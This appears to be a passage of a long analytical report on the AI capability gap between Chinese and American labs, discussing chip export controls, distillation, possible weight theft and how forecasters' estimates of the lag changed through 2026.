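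The lack of that charge is weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights. The victim might not know, or might stay quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation. An intelligence agency that found out might keep the theft secret to protect its sources. Suppose a theft would have a 30% chance of becoming public within a year or two. Hearing nothing in that time would multiply the odds of a theft by 0.7, which would lower a 20% probability to about 15%.

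The evidence is somewhat better for models that Chinese companies have published, because OpenAI and Anthropic can download them and compare the weights with their own. Both companies would have good reason to announce a match, so it is unlikely that any well-known Chinese open-weight model is a lightly altered copy of an American one. A thief could still use stolen weights privately, to generate training data or help with research, and publish only the new model that resulted.

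The distillation campaigns are some evidence that the companies behind them don't have stolen weights. A company with the weights of Claude Opus could run the model on its own chips and read all its reasoning. It would have little need to send Anthropic up to three million requests a day, as Alibaba did at its peak, unless it had too few chips to run the model at that scale. But Chinese intelligence could have stolen weights without giving them to Alibaba.

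## What limits on chips and distillation did to Chinese labs

Leaders of Chinese AI labs have mostly agreed that a shortage of chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In late 2025, DeepSeek attributed V3.2's narrower knowledge to having less training compute than its American competitors. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of passing the leading American labs in the next three to five years. According to The Decoder, leading Chinese researchers at the conference admitted that Chinese models could not keep pace without better hardware.

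Lab leaders who want more chips have a reason to blame a shortage of them, but DeepSeek's explanation is specific enough to check. A model has to learn facts from an enormous amount of text and store them in its parameters, and more efficient attention doesn't help much with either. If compute is the problem, a lab with good methods should be close to the frontier in reasoning and further behind in factual recall. V4 fits that pattern. It slightly beat GPT-5.4 at contest programming but was far behind Gemini in factual recall. Distillation could produce much the same pattern, because training on a stronger model's reasoning can improve a student model's problem solving without teaching it many facts.

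### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

In mid-2025, The Decoder reported, citing The Information, that DeepSeek had put R2, the planned successor to R1, on hold. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, had become scarce after the US banned it, and insiders said Liang was unhappy with R2's performance. DeepSeek had tuned its models for Nvidia hardware, and cloud companies reported that Chinese chips couldn't match it.

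The Financial Times gave another reason in August. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a successful training run on them, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.

The model that DeepSeek was training around the end of the year, presumably V4, had a similar history. According to The Decoder, the first results weren't good enough, and the work started to go well only after DeepSeek switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training. A senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Reuters could not find out what the official based this on.

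These accounts all come from unnamed people, and they don't show that chips caused the whole delay. In May 2025, soon after the H20 ban, DeepSeek released an update that made R1 comparable again to top models from OpenAI and Google. But the company did not release V4 until April 2026, 16 months after V3.

### Training and serving

Huawei's chips are more useful for running a model for customers than for training one. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks and constantly exchange results, so slow connections hold all of them back and one faulty chip can interrupt the run. To serve customers, a company runs many separate copies of the model, each on a small group of chips, so if one group fails, the others keep running.

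Serving a model also places different demands on a chip than training does. To produce each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and its store of earlier text from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. By Nvidia's specifications, the H20 does only about 15% as much arithmetic per second as an H100 but reads its memory about 20% faster, which makes it good for serving models despite being poor for training them.

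DeepSeek gave Huawei a version of V4 several weeks before its release so that Huawei could adapt its software. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek, Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. Running a model on Huawei's chips doesn't show that DeepSeek can train a frontier model on them.

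Serving customers on Huawei chips can still help DeepSeek with training, because it frees Nvidia chips. If a lab used half its Nvidia chips for serving and moved all of that work to Huawei's, it would double its training compute. In the compute formula, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that would cut the lag by about three months. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and serving, because most of its computing goes into generating answers, which is the same kind of work as serving.

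### Where the chips came from

DeepSeek started with a stockpile of chips. According to SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s in 2021, before the US restricted them. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023.

Chinese companies could also buy chips that the US still permitted, though the rules kept changing. The US banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer, and the Trump administration later approved some sales of the more powerful H200. The Chinese government also reduced this supply by pressing companies to import fewer American chips. In November 2026, Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200 (Chan, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, Associated Press, 2026).

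Smuggling is harder to measure. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* describes one alleged method, which The Information attributed to unnamed sources. Companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, in data centers in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. After the equipment passed inspection, the smugglers took it apart and shipped it to China.

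The other main source was rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which Chinese companies could use without importing them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in the development of Kimi K3. According to The Business Times, The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could supply roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* did not list rented chips separately in its account of how China's supply would grow.

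### How much computing power the labs have

The best public estimate of DeepSeek's fleet, about 50,000 Nvidia chips, is getting old. SemiAnalysis made it in January 2025. The AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's AI compute. The most recent figures for Moonshot and Alibaba are amounts of money, which give only a rough idea of their computing power.

Moonshot recently canceled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data center, according to The News International. The B300, a leading Blackwell chip, cost $7.19 an hour to rent in late November, according to an index that The Business Times quotes. At that price, the deal would have bought

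$150 million / $7.19 ≈ 21 million chip-hours

or about 2,400 chips for a year. If each does the work of 2.3 H100s, that is about 17 times the chip time DeepSeek used for V3, and perhaps three to six times what Moonshot needed for the first stage of K3's training. Large customers usually pay less than the index price, so the real number of chips may have been higher. For a company of Moonshot's size, losing this one contract could therefore decide whether it could train a much larger model.

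Alibaba is far richer than DeepSeek. It spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) on capital projects between July and September 2026, 60% more than a year earlier. That is nearly five times SemiAnalysis's estimate of the cost of all DeepSeek's servers, although Alibaba's figure includes buildings and ordinary cloud equipment. Alibaba also designs its own chips, and its chief executive called the new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China.

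Data centers built with Chinese chips have much less computing capacity than the best American sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. If China trained its best model at Horinger and the US trained its best at Colossus 2, the 14-fold difference in capacity would mean a lag of almost 12 months by the formula. In practice, a Chinese lab that can use Nvidia chips elsewhere isn't limited to a site like Horinger.

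### The rule of November 19

On November 19, 2026, the US restricted the use of rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS 2026).

The rule works by controlling the chips that data centers buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a seller needs a license if it knows that a data center will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is

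trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which counts as about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s or about 330 of the newer B200s. The Indonesian deal would have been about seven times the threshold.

A cluster of 750 H100s is big enough for many experiments but too small to train a leading model. Training V3 on it would have taken about five months, and V4 Pro about 15 months at the same speed. A company can't stay under the limit by renting 750 chips in each of several linked data centers, because the rule counts them as one cluster. It could still rent unconnected clusters for work that doesn't need to run in one place, such as serving models. DeepSeek used 512 chips for R1's reasoning stage, which would also have fit under the limit, although labs have since put much more compute into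 reinforcement learning.

Under the rule, data centers that already rented computing power to Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". New projects face the restrictions immediately. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

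The Institute for Progress expected a third of Chinese compute to come from abroad. If the rule removed all of that third, China's overall lag would grow by less than two months under the formula. The effect on a single company could be much larger. Moonshot trains on rented chips abroad, and if it lost three-quarters of its training compute, its lag would grow by about six months.

Early signs suggested that Chinese companies were renting less. The Business Times reported that the index price for renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and November 24, and that data centers in Asia approached American customers to replace Chinese ones. Rental prices change for many reasons, so the fall alone doesn't show that the rule was working.

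### Late models

The largest planned Chinese models were soon behind schedule. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters source who partly blamed American safeguards against distillation for the delay to Zhipu AI's GLM-5.5. The source thought the chip rule could delay the model further, into early 2027 or later.

The chip rule can't explain much of the missed November date, since it took effect only on November 19 and existing rentals could continue. Ordinary engineering problems may also have contributed. GLM-5.5 is four times as large as GLM-5, and a lab's first training run at a new scale often goes wrong. The smaller GLM-5.4, which reused an existing model, came out on November 23.

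Zhipu AI has partly switched on a data center with Chinese chips, but a source close to its plans still expected the US rule to delay GLM-5.5. This suggests that the data center could not yet handle all of the model's training, either because it had too few chips or because training a model of this size on them was too difficult.

Moonshot's case is more clearly about chips. Its last three major models, K2, K2.5 and K3, came out six months apart. If it lost all access to computing abroad, it expected the interval to grow to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 from January to mid-2027. Moonshot had already stepped up its search for capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, so a complete cutoff may not happen.

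Doubling the time between releases doesn't necessarily double the lag. If each new Moonshot model is as close to the frontier on its release date as K3 was, the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Going from six months between releases to 12 then raises the average lag by three months, from three months above its release-day level to six. But if a year's work produces only as much progress as six months' work did before, Moonshot falls a further six months behind every year.

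Larger companies also expected problems. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, Chan reports. Alibaba, which had released Qwen4-Max that week, warned that the rule might affect its plans for data centers abroad. Neither company said how long any delay might last.

### The "nine months" headline

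News reports at the end of November also warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed's headline mentioned that figure alongside export controls and the distillation crackdown, as if it described their combined effect.

But the DeepSeek researchers who probably produced the figure estimated it in October, before the chip rule existed. According to The News International, they were considering only the worst case for distillation, losing all access to American models. If the rule also removed a third of DeepSeek's compute, the formula would add almost two months, making the lag about 11 months.

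DeepSeek's worst case had not happened by early December, at least for the industry as a whole. After OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot began to distill models from Google and Meta. According to Constantin, a person familiar with the company told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work but that Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes. If these models are nearly as good as Claude for distillation, the safeguards delayed Moonshot much less than a complete cutoff would.

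### Two limits at once

The November 2026 chip rule looks like a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one group's circumstances suddenly enough to reveal a cause. Its timing had little to do with how good Chinese models were. The rule followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after news of his relationship with a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy, an allegation Beijing denies. If the rule had been a response to K3's success, its effect would be harder to isolate, because Chinese progress might have slowed after such an unusual jump anyway.

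But the chip rule and the stronger safeguards came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US government and American AI companies clamped down at the same time on methods Chinese developers had long relied on. Suppose a lab falls eight months further behind. By the formula, it might have lost half its compute (three months) and a threefold benefit from distillation (five months), or two-thirds of its compute (five months) and a twofold benefit from distillation (three months).

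Limits on chips and distillation may also do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Reuters reported that distillation could weaken chip controls, because developers can build on the abilities of American models instead of paying for all the computing themselves. A lab that can no longer buy good answers from Claude has to generate and check more of its own, which takes more compute while chip limits are shrinking its supply.

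Comparing companies helps a little to separate the effects of the two limits. Moonshot depends heavily on chips abroad and has found other models to distill, so a long delay to K4 would suggest that chips were the cause. A delay to Tencent's models would be better evidence of the chip rule's effect, because Tencent wasn't among the companies that Anthropic or the US agencies accused of distillation in September. However, Tencent could have distilled American models without anyone noticing.

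AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cites three people who said, a week before the rule, that Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared the scandal would lead to tighter restrictions. Any contracts the companies signed in time would soften or postpone the rule's effects. American models are also improving quickly, so the lag could grow in 2027 even if neither limit slowed a Chinese lab.

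tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The other part comes from the US, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as assistants. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. In that case, the part that comes from American models would slow down too, while the homegrown part would not. The November limits reduce some of the American contribution without slowing the American labs, so they should eventually give a rough idea of how large it was.

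### The case that the limits fail

Critics of the chip controls can point to a long record of Chinese progress under them. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, titled his analysis of the first rules, issued in October 2022, *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*. DeepSeek released V3 a little over two years later. Fortune (2026) concluded that V3 and R1 proved Chinese developers could keep innovating "even with second-tier hardware". In January 2026, Chinese researchers said that they could not keep pace without better chips, and K3 followed six months later.

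This record shows that the controls did not stop Chinese labs, but it is weaker evidence that chips don't matter, because the labs kept getting them. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and Moonshot relied on Nvidia chips abroad for K3. Until November 2026, nobody had seen how the leading Chinese labs would do under controls that also covered large rentals of chips overseas.

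Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* raises a different objection, that American companies have a "commanding resource lead" but can't seem to pull away. It doesn't regard distillation as the major reason. The compute formula offers a simpler explanation. If one side always has ten times as much compute, the lag stays constant, at about ten months when effective compute grows 15-fold a year. American companies would pull away only if their compute or methods improved faster than China's. A constant lag is therefore compatible with compute being very important. But the actual lag has usually been shorter than ten months, and something other than chips must explain the difference.

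Scarcity probably made Chinese labs more efficient in some cases, such as DeepSeek's work on slow connections between chips. But efficient methods are more useful to a lab with many chips than to a lab with few. Moonshot used its efficiency gains to build a much larger model, and both it and Zhipu AI had models of about three trillion parameters finished or in training by late 2026. If scarcity had helped these companies overall, they would have had little reason to rent chips abroad or, as the reports allege, use smuggled ones.

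China's own chips may provide the strongest evidence for the critics. Tech Buzz China Insider argues that China now has the essential components to train frontier models on largely domestic technology, so export controls "may no longer prevent" such training. Lau also said that all Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on domestic chips and that the industry was progressing very fast. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expected the new restrictions to reduce chip supply in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

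These claims are mostly about whether China can train a frontier model without Nvidia, and it may well be able to. The number and size of the models it can train depend on how many chips its factories can make. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese production to reach large volumes no sooner than the early 2030s. If that is right, the pressure to build domestic chips could eventually make the controls ineffective, but probably too late to make up for lost Nvidia chips in 2027.

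## How forecasters changed their estimates

Expert estimates of the Chinese lag fell sharply once, around the time of R1, and have moved less since. In mid-2024, people often put China one or two years behind, according to Liang Wenfeng. By mid-2025, the usual estimate was three to six months. Kimi K3 led some people to cut their estimates to two or three months, or to zero, while others kept theirs. The *AI 2027* team stayed close to its original estimate of the lag but changed its dates for AGI much more. Those dates affect the lag because the team expects China's position to improve in the 2030s.

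### What the scenario's writers made of R1

Critics of *AI 2027* thought it underrated Chinese talent, infrastructure and companies. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project kept its forecast of a three-to-six-month lag through 2028. It called DeepSeek's R1 "very impressive", mainly for its performance at its price, but concluded that Chinese methods had not overtaken American ones, because DeepSeek's real costs were probably closer to $1.6 billion than to the reported $6 million, and Western models of about the same date seemed to give more performance for their price.

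The first reason is weak because the $1.6 billion covers all of DeepSeek's servers rather than a single training run. The second is stronger, although a model's price also depends on how much profit its seller wants. Together, they show only that China wasn't ahead. A critic could accept that and still argue, with support from V3's efficiency, that Chinese labs were good enough to keep up without stealing anything.

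The post doesn't really answer that argument, partly because it uses "stealing" broadly. It says all the big companies constantly steal each other's methods, and its examples include reading a competitor's papers and talking to its model. If those count as stealing, almost any lab that catches up has done so by stealing.

The post also attributed DeepSeek's success to a large purchase of chips just before the sanctions took effect, and predicted that such successes would be "harder to come by" afterwards. Moonshot released K3 about a year later, though with the help of Nvidia chips in other countries.

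### The grading of February 2026

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo checked the scenario's early chapters in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, revenue and compute, had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Lifland and Kokotajlo did not grade the scenario's six-month figure for the Chinese lag, because it appears in the chapter on mid-2026 and they were grading the predictions for 2025. They found the race among American companies closer than they had expected. The scenario put OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind, but Lifland and Kokotajlo now estimated a lead of zero to two months among the top US companies.

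That correction changes what a six-month Chinese lag means. In the forecast, DeepCent was about as far behind as an ordinary American competitor. But if the leading American companies are really within two months of each other, a Chinese company six months behind is an exception, and something particular to China must be holding it back. The obvious candidate is the shortage of chips, so the correction supports the forecast's own explanation of the lag.

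Real progress ran at 65% of the scenario's speed, so six months of it equal about four months in the scenario (6 × 0.65 = 3.9). If that pace had continued, a Chinese lab six months behind would have been closer to the leader in capability than DeepCent was with the same lag. Progress sped up in 2026, however, so this comparison applies best to 2025.

The slower pace also affects when to expect the theft of Agent-2's weights. In the story, that happens in February 2027, 22 months after *AI 2027* came out. If the theft depends on how capable the models are rather than on the date, then at 65% of the pace it would come after about 34 months, in February 2028. The absence of a known theft by December 2026 is therefore very weak evidence about whether the scenario was right.

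### Their estimate after Kimi K3

On August 5, 2026, three weeks after Moonshot announced K3, the same team published a new estimate in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Lifland, Dean, Larsen and two colleagues put the American lead in "raw capabilities" at about four to eight months, slightly longer than their earlier three to six months, while many others were shortening their estimates. The change may not be a deliberate revision, since the ranges overlap and the post doesn't define the lead or say how they measured it.

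The forecasters also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using methods discovered in the US. If Chinese labs would need 12 months to cover a lead equal to four to eight months of American progress, this implies that they would move at a third to two-thirds of the American pace by themselves. This is a rough answer to tilmanr and Schaeffer's question about how much of Chinese capability is homegrown, although the forecasters did not explain how they arrived at a year.

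The two figures serve a different purpose from the one in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, both sides race because the American lead is small. The 2026 post proposes that the US government slow American AI development for safety, and the lead is the time available for doing so. A longer lead makes the proposal look safer, so the team had a reason to prefer a high estimate. In 2025 it had been arguing for stricter enforcement of chip controls, and that argument also depends on the US having a lead worth protecting.

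### Officials, executives and analysts

In the months after R1's release, a common estimate of China's lag was three to six months. Recorded Future, a security intelligence company, gave that range in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025), based on public Elo scores, and said the lag was shrinking. But it thought China was unlikely to overtake the US for any sustained period by 2030. It also compared the debate to the Cold War "missile gap", when American leaders relied on inaccurate figures for Soviet missiles until satellite photographs corrected them in 1961.

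David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, gave the same range in June 2025. The blogger stephenvantran (2025) contrasts this with statements by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who had said at one point that China was "nanoseconds behind" and at another that "China is going to win". The blogger thinks Huang's changing statements honestly reflect different ways to measure the race. But Huang wanted permission to sell chips to China, and his case was stronger if the export controls seemed to be failing.

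Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind, closer than he had thought a year or two earlier. He also said that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could produce a breakthrough beyond the frontier.

In April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". He also testified that Chinese policymakers were trying to use AI across the economy rather than achieve AGI, so he shared Lohn's view that the two countries were partly pursuing different goals. Officials tended to say that the US was ahead without saying by how much. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the two governments could agree on an AI safety protocol only because the US was in the lead.

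Estimates differed most over K3. 凤凰网, in a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, quotes Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Arena and the software company Databricks. Stoica said that people used to put open models, especially Chinese ones, six to nine months behind, but that the gap might now be only two to three months. The same article reports that an unnamed Anthropic executive had said that week that Claude was six to 12 months ahead of its Chinese competitors.

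Other reports gave estimates in between or were hard to interpret. The headline of *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* (Stenlund, 2026) puts China four months behind. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap "within 'weeks'", which could mean either that the lag would be a few weeks long or that it would shrink within a few weeks.

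Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, was more skeptical. In the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), he said K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model, but contrasted Moonshot's claim to match the best American models with the joint US and UK assessment of K3's hacking ability. Moonshot's announcement, however, had admitted that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

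The table collects the dated estimates. Unless it says otherwise, they are backward-looking.

| Date | Who | Lag | Basis | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before R1** | | | | |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Over a year | Release of a Chinese model in GPT-4's class | Raising money for an AI fund |
| July 2024 | Common view, according to Liang | 1–2 years | Not given | Liang wanted to encourage Chinese engineers |
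| **After R1** | | | | |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | 6 months in mid-2026 | Forecast for unreleased models | Worried about a race |
| 2025 | AI Futures Project | 3–6 months through 2028 | Forecast from compute | Wanted stricter chip controls |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3–6 months | Elo scores | Sells threat intelligence |
| June 2025 | David Sacks | 3–6 months | Not given | Ran White House AI policy |
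| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis | Months | Not given | Runs a competing lab |
| April 2026 | Kyle Chan | Several months or more | Not given | None obvious |
| April 2026 | Mahmood | 7 months | Epoch AI's average | Wanted action against China |
| **After V4** | | | | |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3–6 months | Reasoning benchmarks | Its own model |
| May 2026 | CAISI | 8 months | Nine benchmarks | Part of the US government |
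| **After K3** | | | | |
| July 2026 | Anthropic executive | 6–12 months | Not given | Competitor |
| July 2026 | Ion Stoica | 2–3 months | Not given | Co-founded Arena |
| July 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk | Caught up | K3's results | Works on China policy |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | 1–6 months | Two indexes | None obvious |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | 4–8 months; a year to catch up if the US stopped | Not given | Wanted the US to slow down |
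| October 2026 | DeepSeek researchers | 3–6 months | Private estimate | Their own models |
| Autumn 2026 | Zhang Yaqin | 2–3 months | Not given | Works in Chinese AI |

### New evidence and new measures

Most of the fall in the estimated lag between 2024 and 2025 was real. Epoch AI, which used one method throughout, found a lag of 14 months in May 2024. R1 was about four months behind OpenAI's first results for o1. People who had said "one or two years" had good reason to change their estimates.

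Estimates of the lag were three to six months in 2025 and seven or eight months in the spring of 2026. The apparent rise is probably due to a change in how the lag was measured. Recorded Future used Elo scores, which tend to hide differences on hard tasks, while Epoch AI and CAISI combined tests of many abilities. Epoch AI's seven months is also an average for 2023 to 2025, so it includes the year when others estimated three to six months.

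The spring estimates were not independent either, because several witnesses and newspapers were repeating two measurements. Mahmood took the seven-month figure from Epoch AI, and the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* then quoted Mahmood. The eight-month figure that Axios attributed to the Commerce Department was CAISI's measurement for V4.

After K3, much of the apparent change again came from the choice of measure. K3's lag, by scaling01's estimate, was three or four months shorter on the Artificial Analysis index than on Epoch's, so anyone who switched from Epoch's index to the other would have cut their estimate by that much without learning anything about K3. On Epoch's index alone, K3's lag was one to three months shorter than the seven-month average, partly because scaling01 measured it when K3 was new.

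Stoica's estimate of the lag fell by about five months. If the earlier estimate of six to nine months referred to general ability, perhaps one to three months of that drop reflect new evidence. K3 was very close to the frontier in coding and office work, which Stoica could reasonably argue are what customers pay for. That is a good reason to report a separate lag for coding, but it doesn't show that the general lag had fallen so far.

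Two other changes of measure make the estimates harder to compare. Some sources give the gap as a percentage, such as Stanford's 2.7%, which AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* repeats. Others predict how long China will take to catch up instead of measuring how far behind it has been. A Politico article of June 7, which the blog kipcurrierethics (2026) quotes, gave the US at most six to 12 months before China could compete with models such as Mythos Preview. That is longer than most figures in the table, but it is a prediction of when China would reach a particular target.

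Forecasters can avoid some of this by choosing the test in advance, so that nobody can switch to another index after seeing the result. The annual State of AI Report did this when it predicted that a Chinese lab would top a major leaderboard, although a leaderboard isn't an ideal measure of capability. When State of AI last updated its page on the prediction, Chinese models had reached the top five of Arena's ranking but not first place. K3's first place in July was only in front-end coding.

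The speakers' interests explain their estimates less than one might expect, because the same goal can favor a high or a low estimate. Someone who wants stricter chip controls can say that China is far behind, so the controls work, or that it is close, so they are urgent. Anthropic did something like both in 2026, when its executive claimed a lead of six to 12 months and its *2028* paper warned that the lead could shrink to a few months. The speakers' interests are most useful as a reason to discount figures given without a method, which make up about half of the table.

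### Why a later AGI would favor China

The AI Futures Project acknowledged in 2025 that its case for a lasting US lead holds only if AI begins to improve itself rapidly before China can make enough good chips of its own. The team did not expect China to make enough of them until the 2030s.

One of the scenario's writers went further in a reply to a reader, giving China "a very serious chance of overtaking the US" in both compute and frontier capability after 2030. The writer thought China might by then have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the smallest features on the best chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for it. The writer also expected the US to be running short of electrical power by then, but not China. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project published a separate forecast of China's progress in lithography.

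The AI Futures Project has moved its AGI dates both earlier and later. In its scenario, AI 2027, AI becomes able to replace the best human programmers in March 2027. The team now uses a similar milestone, the "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The forecasts below are medians, with an even chance of the milestone coming earlier or later.

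| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the second row. The evaluator METR measures AI progress by the length of programming tasks that models can complete, counted in human working time. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for this length from five and a half months to four. Kokotajlo (2026) also writes that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3 = 6.3). In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again.

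So the team's longer timelines in 2025 weakened its case for an American lead, and its shorter ones in 2026 partly restored it. Kokotajlo's estimate of mid-2028 falls within the period for which the team forecast a three-to-six-month lag. But Lifland's estimate of mid-2030 is close to when that forecast stops being reliable, and he expected superintelligence about two years later.

The AI Futures Project also wrote that if the US kept enforcing its chip controls poorly, the American lead would be slight in 2027 and "near zero in 2030". In the project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that recommends a US–Chinese agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. Together, these statements imply that with poor enforcement, the US would have almost no lead when superintelligence arrived. The team thought that with strict enforcement, the US could keep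 a strong lead until 2035 or later. For anyone who expects AGI around 2030, the chip rule of November 2026 therefore matters more than whether K3 was two months behind or six.

A later date wouldn't help China in every way. American companies would have more time to protect their weights, and the AI Futures Project considered them far from secure against a foreign government in August 2026. American models would also start speeding up research later, and in *AI 2027* that speedup makes a two-month lag so large. But if China had as many chips as the US, its labs could train and run equally large models and would have much less need to steal anyone else's.
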